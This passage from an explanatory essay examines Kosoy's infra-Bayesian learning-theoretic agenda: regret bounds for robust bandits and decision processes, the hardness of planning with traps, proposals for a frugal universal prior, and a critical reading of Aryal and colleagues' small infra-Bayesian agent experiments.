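2. Find the candidate that promises the highest guaranteed reward, and the arm that is supposed to deliver it.
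3. Pull that arm repeatedly and keep a running average of the outcomes.
4. After each pull, look for the candidate that fits this average worst. Its misfit *d* is its distance from the parameter vectors that satisfy the arm's equations exactly. Stop pulling once $\sqrt{\tau}\, d \ge 2(D_Z+1)\eta$, where τ is the number of pulls, $D_Z$ is the dimension of the hypothesis space and η is an allowance for chance.
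5. Discard every candidate whose misfit is more than $\eta/\sqrt{\tau}$, then go back to step 2.

When the agent stops pulling, the worst candidate is at least $2(D_Z+1)$ times as far from the data as the cut-off allows (eight times in three dimensions), so each round of discarding makes the candidate set much narrower in some direction. Kosoy shows that this narrowing can happen only about $D_Z^2$ times, up to logarithmic factors, before the set is too thin for the remaining errors to matter.

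Murphy can't defeat this by varying its choices. Every distribution in the true credal set satisfies the same linear equations, so the average outcome satisfies them too, apart from a chance error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. If Murphy picks outcomes that also fit the optimistic hypothesis, the agent may keep pulling the same arm forever, but it then earns roughly the reward guaranteed under that hypothesis, which is at least as much as the reward guaranteed under the true one.

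### What the bound depends on

Kosoy proves that the regret of IUCB is at most

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{R\, D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6}}{S}\sqrt{N} + D_Z^2\, C\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The average loss per round therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the number of arms doesn't matter.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $D_Z$ | Dimension of the hypothesis space |
| $D_W$ | Number of independent equations that a hypothesis imposes on an arm |
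| $S$ | Sine of the shallowest angle between the solutions of those equations and the edge of the set of possible outcomes |
| $R$ | How unevenly an arm's outcomes respond to the different unknown parameters |
| $C$ | Difference between the highest and lowest reward |

The angle matters because, when *S* is small, a tiny error in the equations can cause a large error in the outcomes they allow. Similarly, if two lines are nearly parallel, shifting one slightly moves their crossing point a long way.

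Kosoy also proves lower bounds on regret, which hold for every algorithm. In one family of problems, the solutions become nearly tangent to the set of possible outcomes as *N* grows, and regret is at least of order $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where *D* is the dimension of the space of arms. For *D* = 101 the exponent is 0.98, so the agent learns almost nothing. The limiting case of this family consists of inequalities, so she can't simply drop the restriction to equations. In another family, with only two parameters, regret grows in proportion to *N* if *R* can grow as fast as $N^{3/2}$. Some dependence on *S* and *R* is therefore unavoidable.

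The upper bound is too loose to help plan an experiment. Kosoy gives a version with explicit constants for problems with finitely many outcomes. Suppose there are four outcomes, rewards lie between −1 and 1, the hypothesis space has three dimensions, and each hypothesis fixes the probability of one event for every arm. Then $D_W$ and *S* are both 1, and *R* is at most 2. The bound on average loss drops below 2, the largest possible loss, only after about 800 million rounds. IUCB may well learn far faster, but the thesis has no simulations to show it.

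Kosoy says that she also ignored how long each round takes to compute, and she leaves open when IUCB, or any other algorithm with low regret, can run efficiently. Steps 2 and 4 are difficult because the agent has to find the best or worst candidate in the whole set and can get stuck at one that is only better or worse than its neighbours. A programmer could check 100 values of each of three parameters, which makes a million combinations, but ten parameters would make 10²⁰. Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper is about the tractability of robust bandits.

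### From bandits to robust decision processes

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) drops the linear equations and allows any class of hypotheses that assign a convex set of distributions to each action. It extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary probabilistic models. The coefficient measures how much an agent can lose under hypotheses that it can't yet tell apart from its current estimate of the world. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always act in a way that either earns nearly the best guaranteed reward or produces information.

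In the robust version, the agent has an estimate $\hat M$ and chooses a distribution *p* over actions. An opponent then puts weights μ, adding up to at most one, on the hypotheses:

$$\min_p \max_\mu \Bigl\{ \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_M - \hat f(a)\bigr] \;:\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[D^2(\hat M(a) \to M(a))\bigr] \le \varepsilon^2 \Bigr\}.$$

Here $V_M$ is the best reward that hypothesis *M* guarantees, and $\hat f(a)$ is the reward the estimate predicts for action *a*. The distance *D* is one-sided, and is zero whenever the estimate lies inside the set *M* allows.

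The one-way distance creates a problem that ordinary learners don't have. Suppose a true hypothesis says that an arm pays at least 0.7, and the arm always pays 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is perfectly consistent with the hypothesis, so by this measure it contains no error, yet the agent will be disappointed every time. Appel and Kosoy therefore need one bound on the estimator's total inaccuracy, β, and another on its total over-optimism, α. If each bound fails with probability at most δ, the regret of their algorithm over *T* rounds is at most

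$$2T \cdot \mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is the coefficient for the worst possible estimate.

The estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's prediction whenever the two disagree. Another bettor, the pessimist, bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. The algorithm sets the prediction so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the predictions kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually have more money than the whole market, which is impossible. The pessimist limits overestimates of reward in the same way.

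This market shows the gap between how much data learning needs and how much computation it needs. For a finite class of N hypotheses, β is at most ln(2N/δ). With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, one for each string of 100 bits, and δ = 0.01, the inaccuracy bound is only about 75. But the market has about 10³⁰ bettors, and the algorithm has to update each bettor's wealth after every observation.

The same calculations are manageable with a short list of hypotheses and few actions and observations. The computation required therefore explains why there are no large experiments, but it is a much weaker reason for the lack of small ones.

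Appel and Kosoy apply their theory to two cases. One is the linear bandits of the 2024 thesis, where the regret bound now grows in proportion to $D_Z$ instead of its square, matching the best possible dependence for ordinary linear bandits. The bound still depends on the angle *S* and the parameter *R*.

The other case is a robust Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, in which Murphy chooses each transition from a convex set. The agent plays episodes of a fixed length *H* and returns to the start after each one. Rewards must also be limited in a particular way. Murphy must have some permitted way of behaving under which the expected reward still to come in the episode never exceeds 1. With *S* states (this *S* is a count, not the sine), *A* actions and *T* episodes, regret is at most

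$$\tilde{O}\bigl(H\sqrt{S^3 A\, T}\bigr).$$

An agent that has to live one continuous life, with no return to the start, falls outside this result.

The best earlier bound, by Yi Tian and colleagues, grows like $T^{2/3}$, so the new one is better in the long run. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes better only after about $S^7A$ episodes, which is 40 million for ten states and four actions.

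Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for these processes is not computationally efficient. It treats a whole policy as a single action, and with ten states, four actions and twenty steps per episode there are more than 10¹²⁰ deterministic policies. They prove that one suitable policy per episode is enough, but not that it can be found quickly. A polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ exists for closely related two-player games, but it requires observing the opponent's moves. Here the opponent is Murphy, whose choices stand for whatever the agent can't model, so it makes little sense to assume that the agent can observe them. When the paper came out in June 2025, it was not known whether such an algorithm exists without that assumption.

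### Large worlds and long passwords

A world with only ten states is very small. If an agent instead had to reason about 20 objects, each of which can be in 10 states, there would be 10²⁰ joint states. A planner that processed a billion of them per second would take more than 3,000 years to go through them all once. More data wouldn't help either, because the bound for robust decision processes contains the cube of the number of states, which is now 10⁶⁰.

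The description of such a world can still be short. If the objects don't affect one another, 20 tables of 100 transition probabilities each are enough to describe any one action. An agent that used this structure could plan for each object separately. So realistic agents need hypotheses that describe a world by its parts, and algorithms that never write out the full list of states.

But a short description doesn't guarantee fast learning, as the locked terminal showed. A 20-bit password has a little over a million possible values, and a faster processor won't help, because the agent has to test each guess by typing it in.

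In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy uses this game to rule out a regret bound that might otherwise seem reasonable. The bound is a polynomial in the length of the environment's description and in the number of steps needed to get from any state to any other, multiplied by $T^\gamma$ for some γ below 1. For an *n*-bit password, both quantities grow roughly in proportion to *n*, so after 2ⁿ key presses the bound would allow a loss of only $2^{\gamma n}$ times a polynomial in *n*. But by then the agent has made only 2ⁿ/*n* attempts, so it is probably still locked out and has lost nearly 2ⁿ units of reward, which is far more than the bound allows when *n* is large.

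Kosoy proposes changing what counts as learning. The password is pure random information, so it can be found only by trial and error. She would like to split an environment's description into a structured part, which a good agent should learn quickly, and a random part, which the theory would treat more like the outcome of a coin toss. Algorithmic statistics has a measure of the structured part, called sophistication, but a regret bound based on it is still only a hope. Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo avoid the problem in a related setting by assuming that random actions are likely to reach every state, which rules out long passwords.

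### Planning when mistakes are permanent

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that traps make even an approximately Bayes-optimal policy NP-hard to find, including when the agent has a short list of simple hypotheses and the true one is on it. If a problem is NP-hard, a polynomial-time method for solving it would also give polynomial-time methods for thousands of well-known problems for which none is known.

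One of those problems is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that *m* conditions, called clauses, all hold. Each clause involves three different variables, as in "the first is true, or the fourth is false, or the seventh is true". Any 3-SAT problem can be turned into a planning problem with traps.

The agent has *m* equally likely hypotheses, one for each clause, and sets the variables one at a time. Under each hypothesis, the agent wins permanently as soon as it sets a variable to a value that satisfies the corresponding clause, and loses permanently if it reaches the end without doing so. Each hypothesis is deterministic and has only *n* + 2 states. Planning for any one hypothesis alone is trivial, because the agent can win by setting any of the clause's three variables correctly.

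But the agent doesn't know which clause counts. Until it wins, it sees the same thing under every hypothesis that is still possible, so its policy amounts to choosing one value for each variable. Its chance of winning is the fraction of clauses that those values satisfy. It can be certain of winning only if some choice of values satisfies every clause, so an agent that always found the best policy would also solve 3-SAT.

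The problem was hard because the agent had only one chance. If it can start again after losing, it can set every variable to true on its first try and every variable to false on its second. Any clause holds under at least one of these assignments, so the agent always wins within two tries.

The number of hypotheses in this construction is small only in the sense that it grows at the same rate as the puzzle. If it stayed fixed at five, for example, planning would be easy because the agent could track which of the 32 possible subsets of hypotheses still fitted its observations.

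A good policy can be easier to compute than the best one, but only up to a point. Random values satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that beating 7/8 by any fixed margin is NP-hard, even when all the clauses can be satisfied at once. So unless P = NP, no efficient method can do much better than random choice on this family of planning problems.

Kosoy suggests looking for similar limits on Bayesian planning in general, with the unique games conjecture as one possible basis. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Limits derived from the conjecture now depend only on P and NP being different. Someone would still have to derive such a limit for Bayesian planning.

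Another result from the same month weakens what NP-hardness implies about running time. People often assumed that an NP-hard problem needs exponential time in the worst case, usually because of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT does. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on October 26. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Planning with traps is still NP-hard, and whether P equals NP is still open, but nobody can now use the hypothesis to argue that such planning takes exponential time. The practical difference may be small, since even a running time of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ would mean 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a puzzle with 10,000 variables.

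NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and real problems may be easier. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that people often foresee a trap from a general theory and then test the theory in some easy and harmless way, such as by poking an unfamiliar object with a stick. This works if dangers resemble one another or come with some warning, but the traps in the 3-SAT construction do neither. A prior that used such regularities might allow efficient planning, but someone would first have to specify it.

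### The search for a frugal universal prior

Kosoy wants a frugal universal prior to favour simple hypotheses, be rich enough for the real world, and meet two computational requirements. First, an agent must be able to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in a feasible time, which could mean time polynomial in the length of the hypothesis and of the agent's history. Second, if there are no traps, a feasible algorithm must be able to learn which hypothesis is true, with a good regret bound.

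Capping the running time of AIXI's programs doesn't produce such a prior, perhaps because the cap is unrelated to how the programs are built from simpler parts. Kosoy thinks it plausible that transformers already learn such a prior, but even then theorists would lack a definition they could prove things about. She therefore looks for a new language for writing hypotheses, and in 2023 she listed three starting points.

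Compositional polytope-MDPs need the least computation. Their description language has two operations. One places separate processes side by side, each running at its own pace, and the other builds slow processes out of faster ones. An agent can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, which is what the 20 separate objects require. But processes placed side by side can't interact, while real objects collide and people react to one another. Kosoy's list of further work includes adding more operations, proving regret bounds and making an infra-Bayesian version.

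String machines are much more expressive. They are based on diagrams from category theory, in which boxes joined by wires show how a complicated process is built from simple ones. Kosoy's framework turns these diagrams into automata, which can include randomness and represent Markov decision processes. One version can build any Turing machine, which brings back AIXI's problem of programs that never halt. There are natural ways to restrict the language, but in 2023 it was unclear how much each restricted version could express, and algorithms for planning and learning with them were left for future research.

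Infra-Bayesian logic is the only one of the three designed for imprecise beliefs. A predicate such as "is red", which stands for a set of things in ordinary logic, here stands for an object much like an infradistribution, so a single sentence can combine probabilities with Knightian uncertainty. The "and" of two such objects is their intersection, and the "or" is the smallest convex set that contains both. A hypothesis would be a list of sentences, and shorter lists would get more weight in the prior.

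The full version of this logic has no working semantics, meaning that nobody has found a consistent way to say what all its sentences refer to. Because it is a higher-order logic, its sentences can be about predicates as well as things, which requires its operations to be continuous, but "and" is not continuous. For example, joining the claims that a quantity is exactly 0.5 and that it is exactly 0.5 + *e* with "and" gives a contradiction for every positive *e*, however small, but not when *e* is zero, because the two claims are then the same. Researchers have tried several other kinds of mathematical space, but none met all the requirements, and they couldn't tell whether the obstacle was a technicality or a sign of something deeper.

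A simpler version, which can't make statements about predicates, does work for finite sets. It can describe decision processes with finitely many states where the agent sees only part of the state and Murphy chooses the transitions. There are hints that the most basic fragment, which only joins whole statements with words like "and" and "or", may be easier to compute with than its classical counterpart, but nobody has confirmed this.

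An infra-Bayesian counterpart of AIXI could do without the logic. Each hypothesis could be a program that queries an unspecified oracle, and its credal set would cover every environment that some choice of oracle could produce. A prior over these hypotheses would favour simple ones and include very rich ones, but the programs, like AIXI's, might never halt.

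## What would count as a test, and the experiments that exist

Nobody has run an infra-Bayesian agent on a large problem because doing so would take too much computation. Small problems are feasible, and in May 2026 Aryal and colleagues published experiments on several. The agenda makes very different kinds of claims, so how much can be learned from these experiments depends on which claim they test.

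### Four kinds of test

Researchers can run an algorithm to check that it does what a theorem says, or compare it with rival methods on the same task. They can also measure whether trained systems fit the theory's description of an agent, or use the theory to predict or change the behaviour of a model as large as the ones companies deploy.

| Test | Example for this agenda | What a bad result would count against |
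|---|---|---|
| Check an implementation | See whether a bandit algorithm's average loss shrinks as fast as its regret bound requires | The code, or very occasionally the proof |
| Compare with rivals | Give infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents the same bandit and the same information | The claim that the method is worth using on such tasks |
| Measure trained systems | Look for sets of distributions inside a trained network | The theory as a description of that network |
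| Predict or change a deployed-scale model | Forecast how a commercial model will act in unfamiliar conditions, then check | The claim that the theory helps with alignment in practice |

Infra-Bayesianism is mainly a norm for how an agent with given hypotheses should ideally choose and update. Running an implementation can't refute a norm, and if the program violates a correctly proved theorem, the program has a bug. A run can still show how loose a bound is. For example, Kosoy's bandit algorithm IUCB might do well long before its guarantee becomes meaningful.

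Kosoy has suggested that transformers already learn something like a frugal universal prior. This is a claim about actual networks, so measurements could refute it once someone states it precisely enough.

Evidence can refute a theory as a description of behaviour without refuting it as a norm. For instance, people's usual choices in Ellsberg's urn are good evidence that they don't maximise expected utility, but not that they shouldn't.

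Comparisons with rival methods are harder to interpret, because a researcher can get either result by choosing the task. Worst-case reasoning will do well when a hidden danger is real and badly when it isn't. A comparison is therefore more convincing if someone else designed the task, or if the result holds over a wide range of dangers. No score on a task can prove that worst-case reasoning is irrational, but if it keeps losing to simpler methods on realistic tasks, an engineer has a good reason to drop it.

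### The agenda's output in 2025

Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, covers the year to 30 November 2025. The six outputs it lists for the learning-theoretic agenda amount to four separate works, although the *Theory* page on the review's website counts them as six papers. One entry is the LessWrong category page for infra-Bayesianism, which collects posts. Another, *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, is a forum post announcing Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which is also on the list.

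None of the four works contains an experiment. Appel and Kosoy's paper consists of about 13 pages of results followed by proofs. Two of the others are an introductory essay on what is wrong with Bayesianism for AI alignment and a theoretical piece on infra-Bayesian physicalism.

The fourth is a learning-theory paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026), which lets a learner predict several labels at once, as when a forecaster says "rain or snow". The prediction counts as correct if one of the labels comes true and the true hypothesis allows all of them, so the forecaster can't succeed just by naming every kind of weather. Kosoy had hoped the framework would lead to efficient algorithms for learning about a world made of parts. In *Paper: Ambiguous Online Learning*, a forum discussion of the work, she says that her attempts "haven't produced much so far" and that she is now more optimistic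 about other approaches.

The count is only a rough guide. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and warns that a paper's absence is not strong evidence that it is unimportant. A commenter also found made-up titles in the entry for a different agenda. Still, Kosoy commented on the review, and an experimental paper on infra-Bayesianism would have been hard to miss. The agenda also had only an estimated three full-time staff. Sparse coding, a way of breaking a network's internal activity into interpretable parts, had 44 listed outputs and an estimated 50 to 100 people.

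### How the first infra-Bayesian agent works

Six months after the period covered by the review, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted their paper, and their code is public.

The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. Without states, it faces the same options every round whatever it chose before, so it never has to plan several steps ahead.

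An infradistribution usually has infinitely many members, so the agent stores only the corners of the set. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the value of any bet is a straight-line function of that probability. Its minimum is therefore at one end of the range, so the agent needs only the two a-measures at the ends. The same reasoning works in higher dimensions. Aryal and colleagues call the corners they need "extremal minimal points". The agent can ignore any a-measure that is a weighted average of others, and any that never determines a lower expectation.

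The infra-Bayesian update is linear before rescaling, so it doesn't create new corners. The agent can update each stored a-measure and ignore the rest of the set. How much this saves depends on the shape of the set. If each of two arms has a range of possible reward probabilities, the ranges form a rectangle with four corners. With twenty arms, there would be more than a million corners.

The agent also compresses its history. For each arm it keeps only *N*, the number of pulls, and *R*, the number of rewards. A measure for that arm is a mixture of reward probabilities $p_i$ with weights $c_i$, and it gives a particular history the probability

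$$\sum_i c_i\, p_i^{R} (1-p_i)^{N-R}.$$

Updating the two counts is then enough to reproduce Bayes' rule within each measure.

To choose an action, the agent calculates the lower expectation of each policy in a fixed list and draws an action from the policy with the highest. It then updates on the result. The list has to include policies that choose at random, because these can hedge better than any single action. In the urn example, tossing a coin to decide between betting on black and yellow guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3, although neither bet guarantees anything alone.

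This search is easy with two arms, because in steps of one percentage point there are only 101 policies to check. With ten arms and the same step size, there would be about four trillion.

Leaving out states also avoids the most computationally demanding part of the update, working out what the agent would have earned after observations it didn't make. In a single round of a bandit, that is just the reward for the other outcome.

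### Two bandits

Aryal and colleagues first checked that their agent reduces to a Bayesian one when it should. They gave it a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses, with the same equal weights, as an ordinary Bayesian agent. Both agents then played four two-armed bandits in which the second arm was better. With matching random seeds, the two agents made identical choices and had identical regret.

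The code passed this implementation check. But the minimum over one a-measure is the value of that a-measure, so the check doesn't test the part of the theory that differs from Bayes.

In the next experiment, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly adversarial mechanism chooses both probabilities anew each round, so past rewards don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst-case probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2.

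Aryal and colleagues report that its worst-case regret is lower than that of the classical agents. Regret is the loss compared with pulling the better arm under the true probabilities. Always pulling arm 2 has its highest regret, 0.3 a round, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. Always pulling arm 1 has its highest regret, 0.5 a round, when they are 0.3 and 0.8.

The classical agents were easy to beat because each was certain of one corner of the rectangle. Even so, arm 2 is better at three of the four corners, and only an agent certain of 0.7 and 0.4 pulls arm 1. A Bayesian with a uniform prior expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, so it makes the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the ranges alone don't determine a prior, so a Bayesian has to add an assumption. In this example, though, most natural assumptions lead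 to arm 2.

Maximin doesn't minimise worst-case regret either. An agent that pulls arm 2 with probability 5/8 and arm 1 with probability 3/8 has an expected loss of at most 0.19 a round, compared with 0.3 for the infra-Bayesian agent, but its guaranteed reward is about 0.36 instead of 0.4. An agent that always pulls arm 2 has no regret if regret is measured against the guaranteed reward of 0.4, as in Kosoy's regret bounds.

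Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, would have been a much stronger baseline. With two arms and suitable tuning, its expected total reward over *T* rounds falls short of the better arm's by at most about $1.7\sqrt{T}$. Since arm 2's expected reward is always at least 0.4, Exp3 is guaranteed an expected reward of at least 0.38 per round, averaged over 10,000 rounds.

Exp3 would also switch to arm 1 if that arm kept giving higher rewards, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent never switches. Aryal and colleagues defend staying with arm 2 because a hostile mechanism could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward. This can mislead Exp3 for a while, but its bound still holds in that case. Over a long run, the older algorithm offers almost the same guarantee as the infra-Bayesian agent and gets a much better result in a favorable environment.

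### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues put 1 in the transparent box and, if the predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box, 10 in the opaque one. The agent takes one box with probability *p*. The predictor reads *p* and has accuracy α, which runs from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. It predicts one-boxing with probability

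$$p(2\alpha - 1) + (1-\alpha).$$

The agent gets whatever is in the opaque box either way, and adds the 1 from the transparent box with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected reward is therefore

$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1) + 1-\alpha\,] + (1-p) \;=\; 11 - 10\alpha + p\,(20\alpha - 11).$$

If α is above 0.55, the reward rises with *p* and the agent should always take one box. Below 0.55 it should always take both, and at exactly 0.55 every policy earns 5.5. The threshold is close to 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing, because the opaque prize is ten times the transparent one. With the usual prizes of $1 million and $1,000, it would be 0.5005.

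In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy and earned the expected amount. Aryal and colleagues report the same result in a coordination game and in versions of Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death waits in whichever city he expects the agent to choose. In that puzzle, the best policy can be to choose at random.

These results are much weaker evidence for infra-Bayesianism than they may seem. The agent had the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and it had no Knightian uncertainty, so there was nothing to learn and no worst case to consider. It only had to search a list of policies for the one with the highest expected reward, which any planner with the same table could do.

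They also argue that evidential decision theory reaches the right answer for the wrong reason, whereas their agent reaches it for the right one. But average rewards don't show why an agent chose an answer. The experiment compared the simulated agent only with the calculated optimum, and the case against causal decision theory rests on an argument about what a causal agent would do. So the experiment was another implementation check, in this case of the policy search.

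### What ordinary learners do with a predictor

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) had already reported experiments with unmodified learning agents in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents learned the actions that maximise expected utility, and what they learned depended heavily on the choice of rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a general theory of agents that keep a running estimate of the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. It proves that if such an agent settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes is the best available, given that it is following that policy.

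With a perfect predictor and payoffs of 10 and 1, an agent that takes one box with probability *p* earns 10*p* on average when it one-boxes and 10*p* + 1 when it two-boxes. Two-boxing looks better by 1 at every *p*, so the agent does it more and more often. The predictor predicts this, and the agent ends up earning 1 a round when it could have had 10. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here. An agent that stops exploring too soon may keep one-boxing, but only because it never finds out that two-boxing seems to pay more.

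Some learners never settle on a policy. In the version of Death in Damascus that Bell and colleagues use, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner almost always takes the action it estimates to be best and occasionally explores, so it can't converge to an even split. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions that pushes even a more gradual learner away from the only ratifiable policy.

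Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy α, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary decision process. One-boxing pays 10α and two-boxing pays 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is still better when α is above 0.55, but an ordinary learner can learn the better choice by trial and error. Ordinary learning has difficulty only when the predictor responds to the agent's policy, which makes that the interesting case for infra-Bayesianism. A good experiment would make an infra-Bayesian agent learn the predictor's behaviour from rewards alone and run an ordinary learner alongside it.

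Some of the tools for such a test already exist. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) released an open-source library of environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. An infra-Bayesian agent that did well in these environments would have passed a test that its own designers didn't build.

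### The trap bandit

The fourth experiment by Aryal and colleagues is the most informative, because the infra-Bayesian agent must learn and is compared with a real rival. There are two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe, with a loss of 1,000. The agent can keep choosing after a catastrophe, so despite the name, this isn't a trap in the sense of an irreversible transition.

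All the agents have ordinary probabilities for which arm is better. The Bayesian agents also have a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to this and treats it as Knightian uncertainty. "Greedy" agents always take the action that currently looks best. The others use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true.

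| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
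| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When nearly every world is risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian that is almost sure its world is safe. It does exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior.

In the risky worlds, the greedy agents' regrets are multiples of 9.6, apart from one median that falls halfway between two of them. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, one pull of the trapped arm has an expected loss of 9.6, since that arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 and the other is worth 0.3. An agent's regret therefore seems to reflect how many times it pulled the trapped arm. The maximum of 960 corresponds to 100 pulls, so a run seems to last 100 rounds.

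The mistaken Bayesian's median of 609.6 therefore corresponds to about 63 pulls of the trapped arm. The agent presumably kept pulling that arm until the first catastrophe proved that the world was risky. If each pull has a 1% chance of catastrophe, the probability of at least one in 100 pulls is 63%, close to the observed rate of 65%.

In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in reward compared with the better arm, so an agent can lose at most 40 in 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent's median loss was 39.6, which corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times. Choosing arms at random would have lost about 20. The agent's caution makes it look for the arm with the lower reward, because in a risky world that arm is the safe one. It then avoids the other arm, so it never gathers the evidence that the world is safe.

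Taking the medians as typical losses, the infra-Bayesian agent loses about 39 more than the confident Bayesian in a safe world and about 600 less in a risky one. Its caution therefore reduces the average loss if more than about 6% of worlds are risky. Aryal and colleagues tested only 1% and 99%, where it is easiest to tell which agent does better, and they acknowledge that the agent's caution increases its losses when most worlds are safe.

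The mistaken prior was also extreme, giving a 1% chance to something that happened 99% of the time. Once a greedy Bayesian knows which arm is better, it compares 0.3 with 0.7 − 10*r*, where *r* is its probability that the world is risky, so it becomes cautious whenever *r* is above 4%. A Bayesian that started at 50% because it had no idea how common risky worlds were would also have avoided the trapped arm. It would have been too cautious in safe worlds as well, so on this task the infra-Bayesian agent behaves much like a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior.

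Infra-Bayesianism also allows options between a precise prior and complete ignorance. An agent could believe that at most 3% of worlds are risky, with no view about where in that range the figure lies. Its worst case for the better arm would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is still more than 0.3, so it would take the better arm. If its range went up to 10%, it would be cautious. Nobody has published results for an agent like this, although credal sets are meant to represent such partial knowledge. Testing one would also make the comparison fairer, because both agents could start from the same imperfect evidence about the danger.

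### What nobody has run yet

The trap bandit and the bandit with ranges both count as comparisons with rivals, though the first was narrow and the rivals in the second were weak. The other two experiments were implementation checks. Aryal and colleagues didn't study trained networks or deployed models, so they didn't test whether the theory describes anything in existing systems.

They also did not test the agenda's main theorems about learning. Their agent is greedy, while IUCB and the algorithm in Appel and Kosoy's paper both include ways to force exploration. The regret bounds for those algorithms don't apply to a greedy agent, so the agent's failure to discover that a world is safe isn't evidence against those bounds.

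A small test of IUCB would take little compute. With three unknown parameters, a laptop can check a grid of a million candidate hypotheses in a fraction of a second, so 100,000 rounds would take hours at most. Such a run could show whether the average loss is far below the bound, and how much worse the algorithm performs when the angle *S* is small. It would also let anyone planning a larger experiment estimate how much data they would need, though it wouldn't show that infra-Bayesianism is right.

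Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation (in practice, usually neural networks) as open problems. They say some of the future work is already under way and give priority to multi-step decisions. As of early December 2026, no follow-up with multi-step decisions or a neural network seems to have appeared.

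## Whether trained networks hold anything like infra-Bayesian beliefs

Aryal and colleagues wrote infra-Bayesian beliefs into their agent by hand. Researchers could also look for such beliefs in networks designed without the theory in mind. One reason to look is that Kosoy has suggested transformers, the type of network behind most language models, already learn a frugal universal prior. If she is right, theorists could find the prior by studying trained networks and wouldn't have to invent it themselves.

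In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she gives two reasons for not making this a priority. Academics already work hard on the theory of deep learning, including through singular learning theory. A breakthrough might also help people build more powerful AI, so she wants anyone who works on it to be ready to keep results private. Both reasons count against seeking a general theory of why deep learning works, but they count much less against measuring the beliefs of one small network, since that would hardly make anyone's models more powerful.

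### What would have to be true

In a video interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy was more tentative. She said that networks do well on real problems either because the world has some property that makes it learnable, or because networks learn a class of hypotheses that captures much of the world. Nobody can yet describe that class mathematically, except in simple cases such as networks with two or three layers. The class can't include everything a network could compute, since theorists can prove that one network sometimes can't feasibly learn what another computes.

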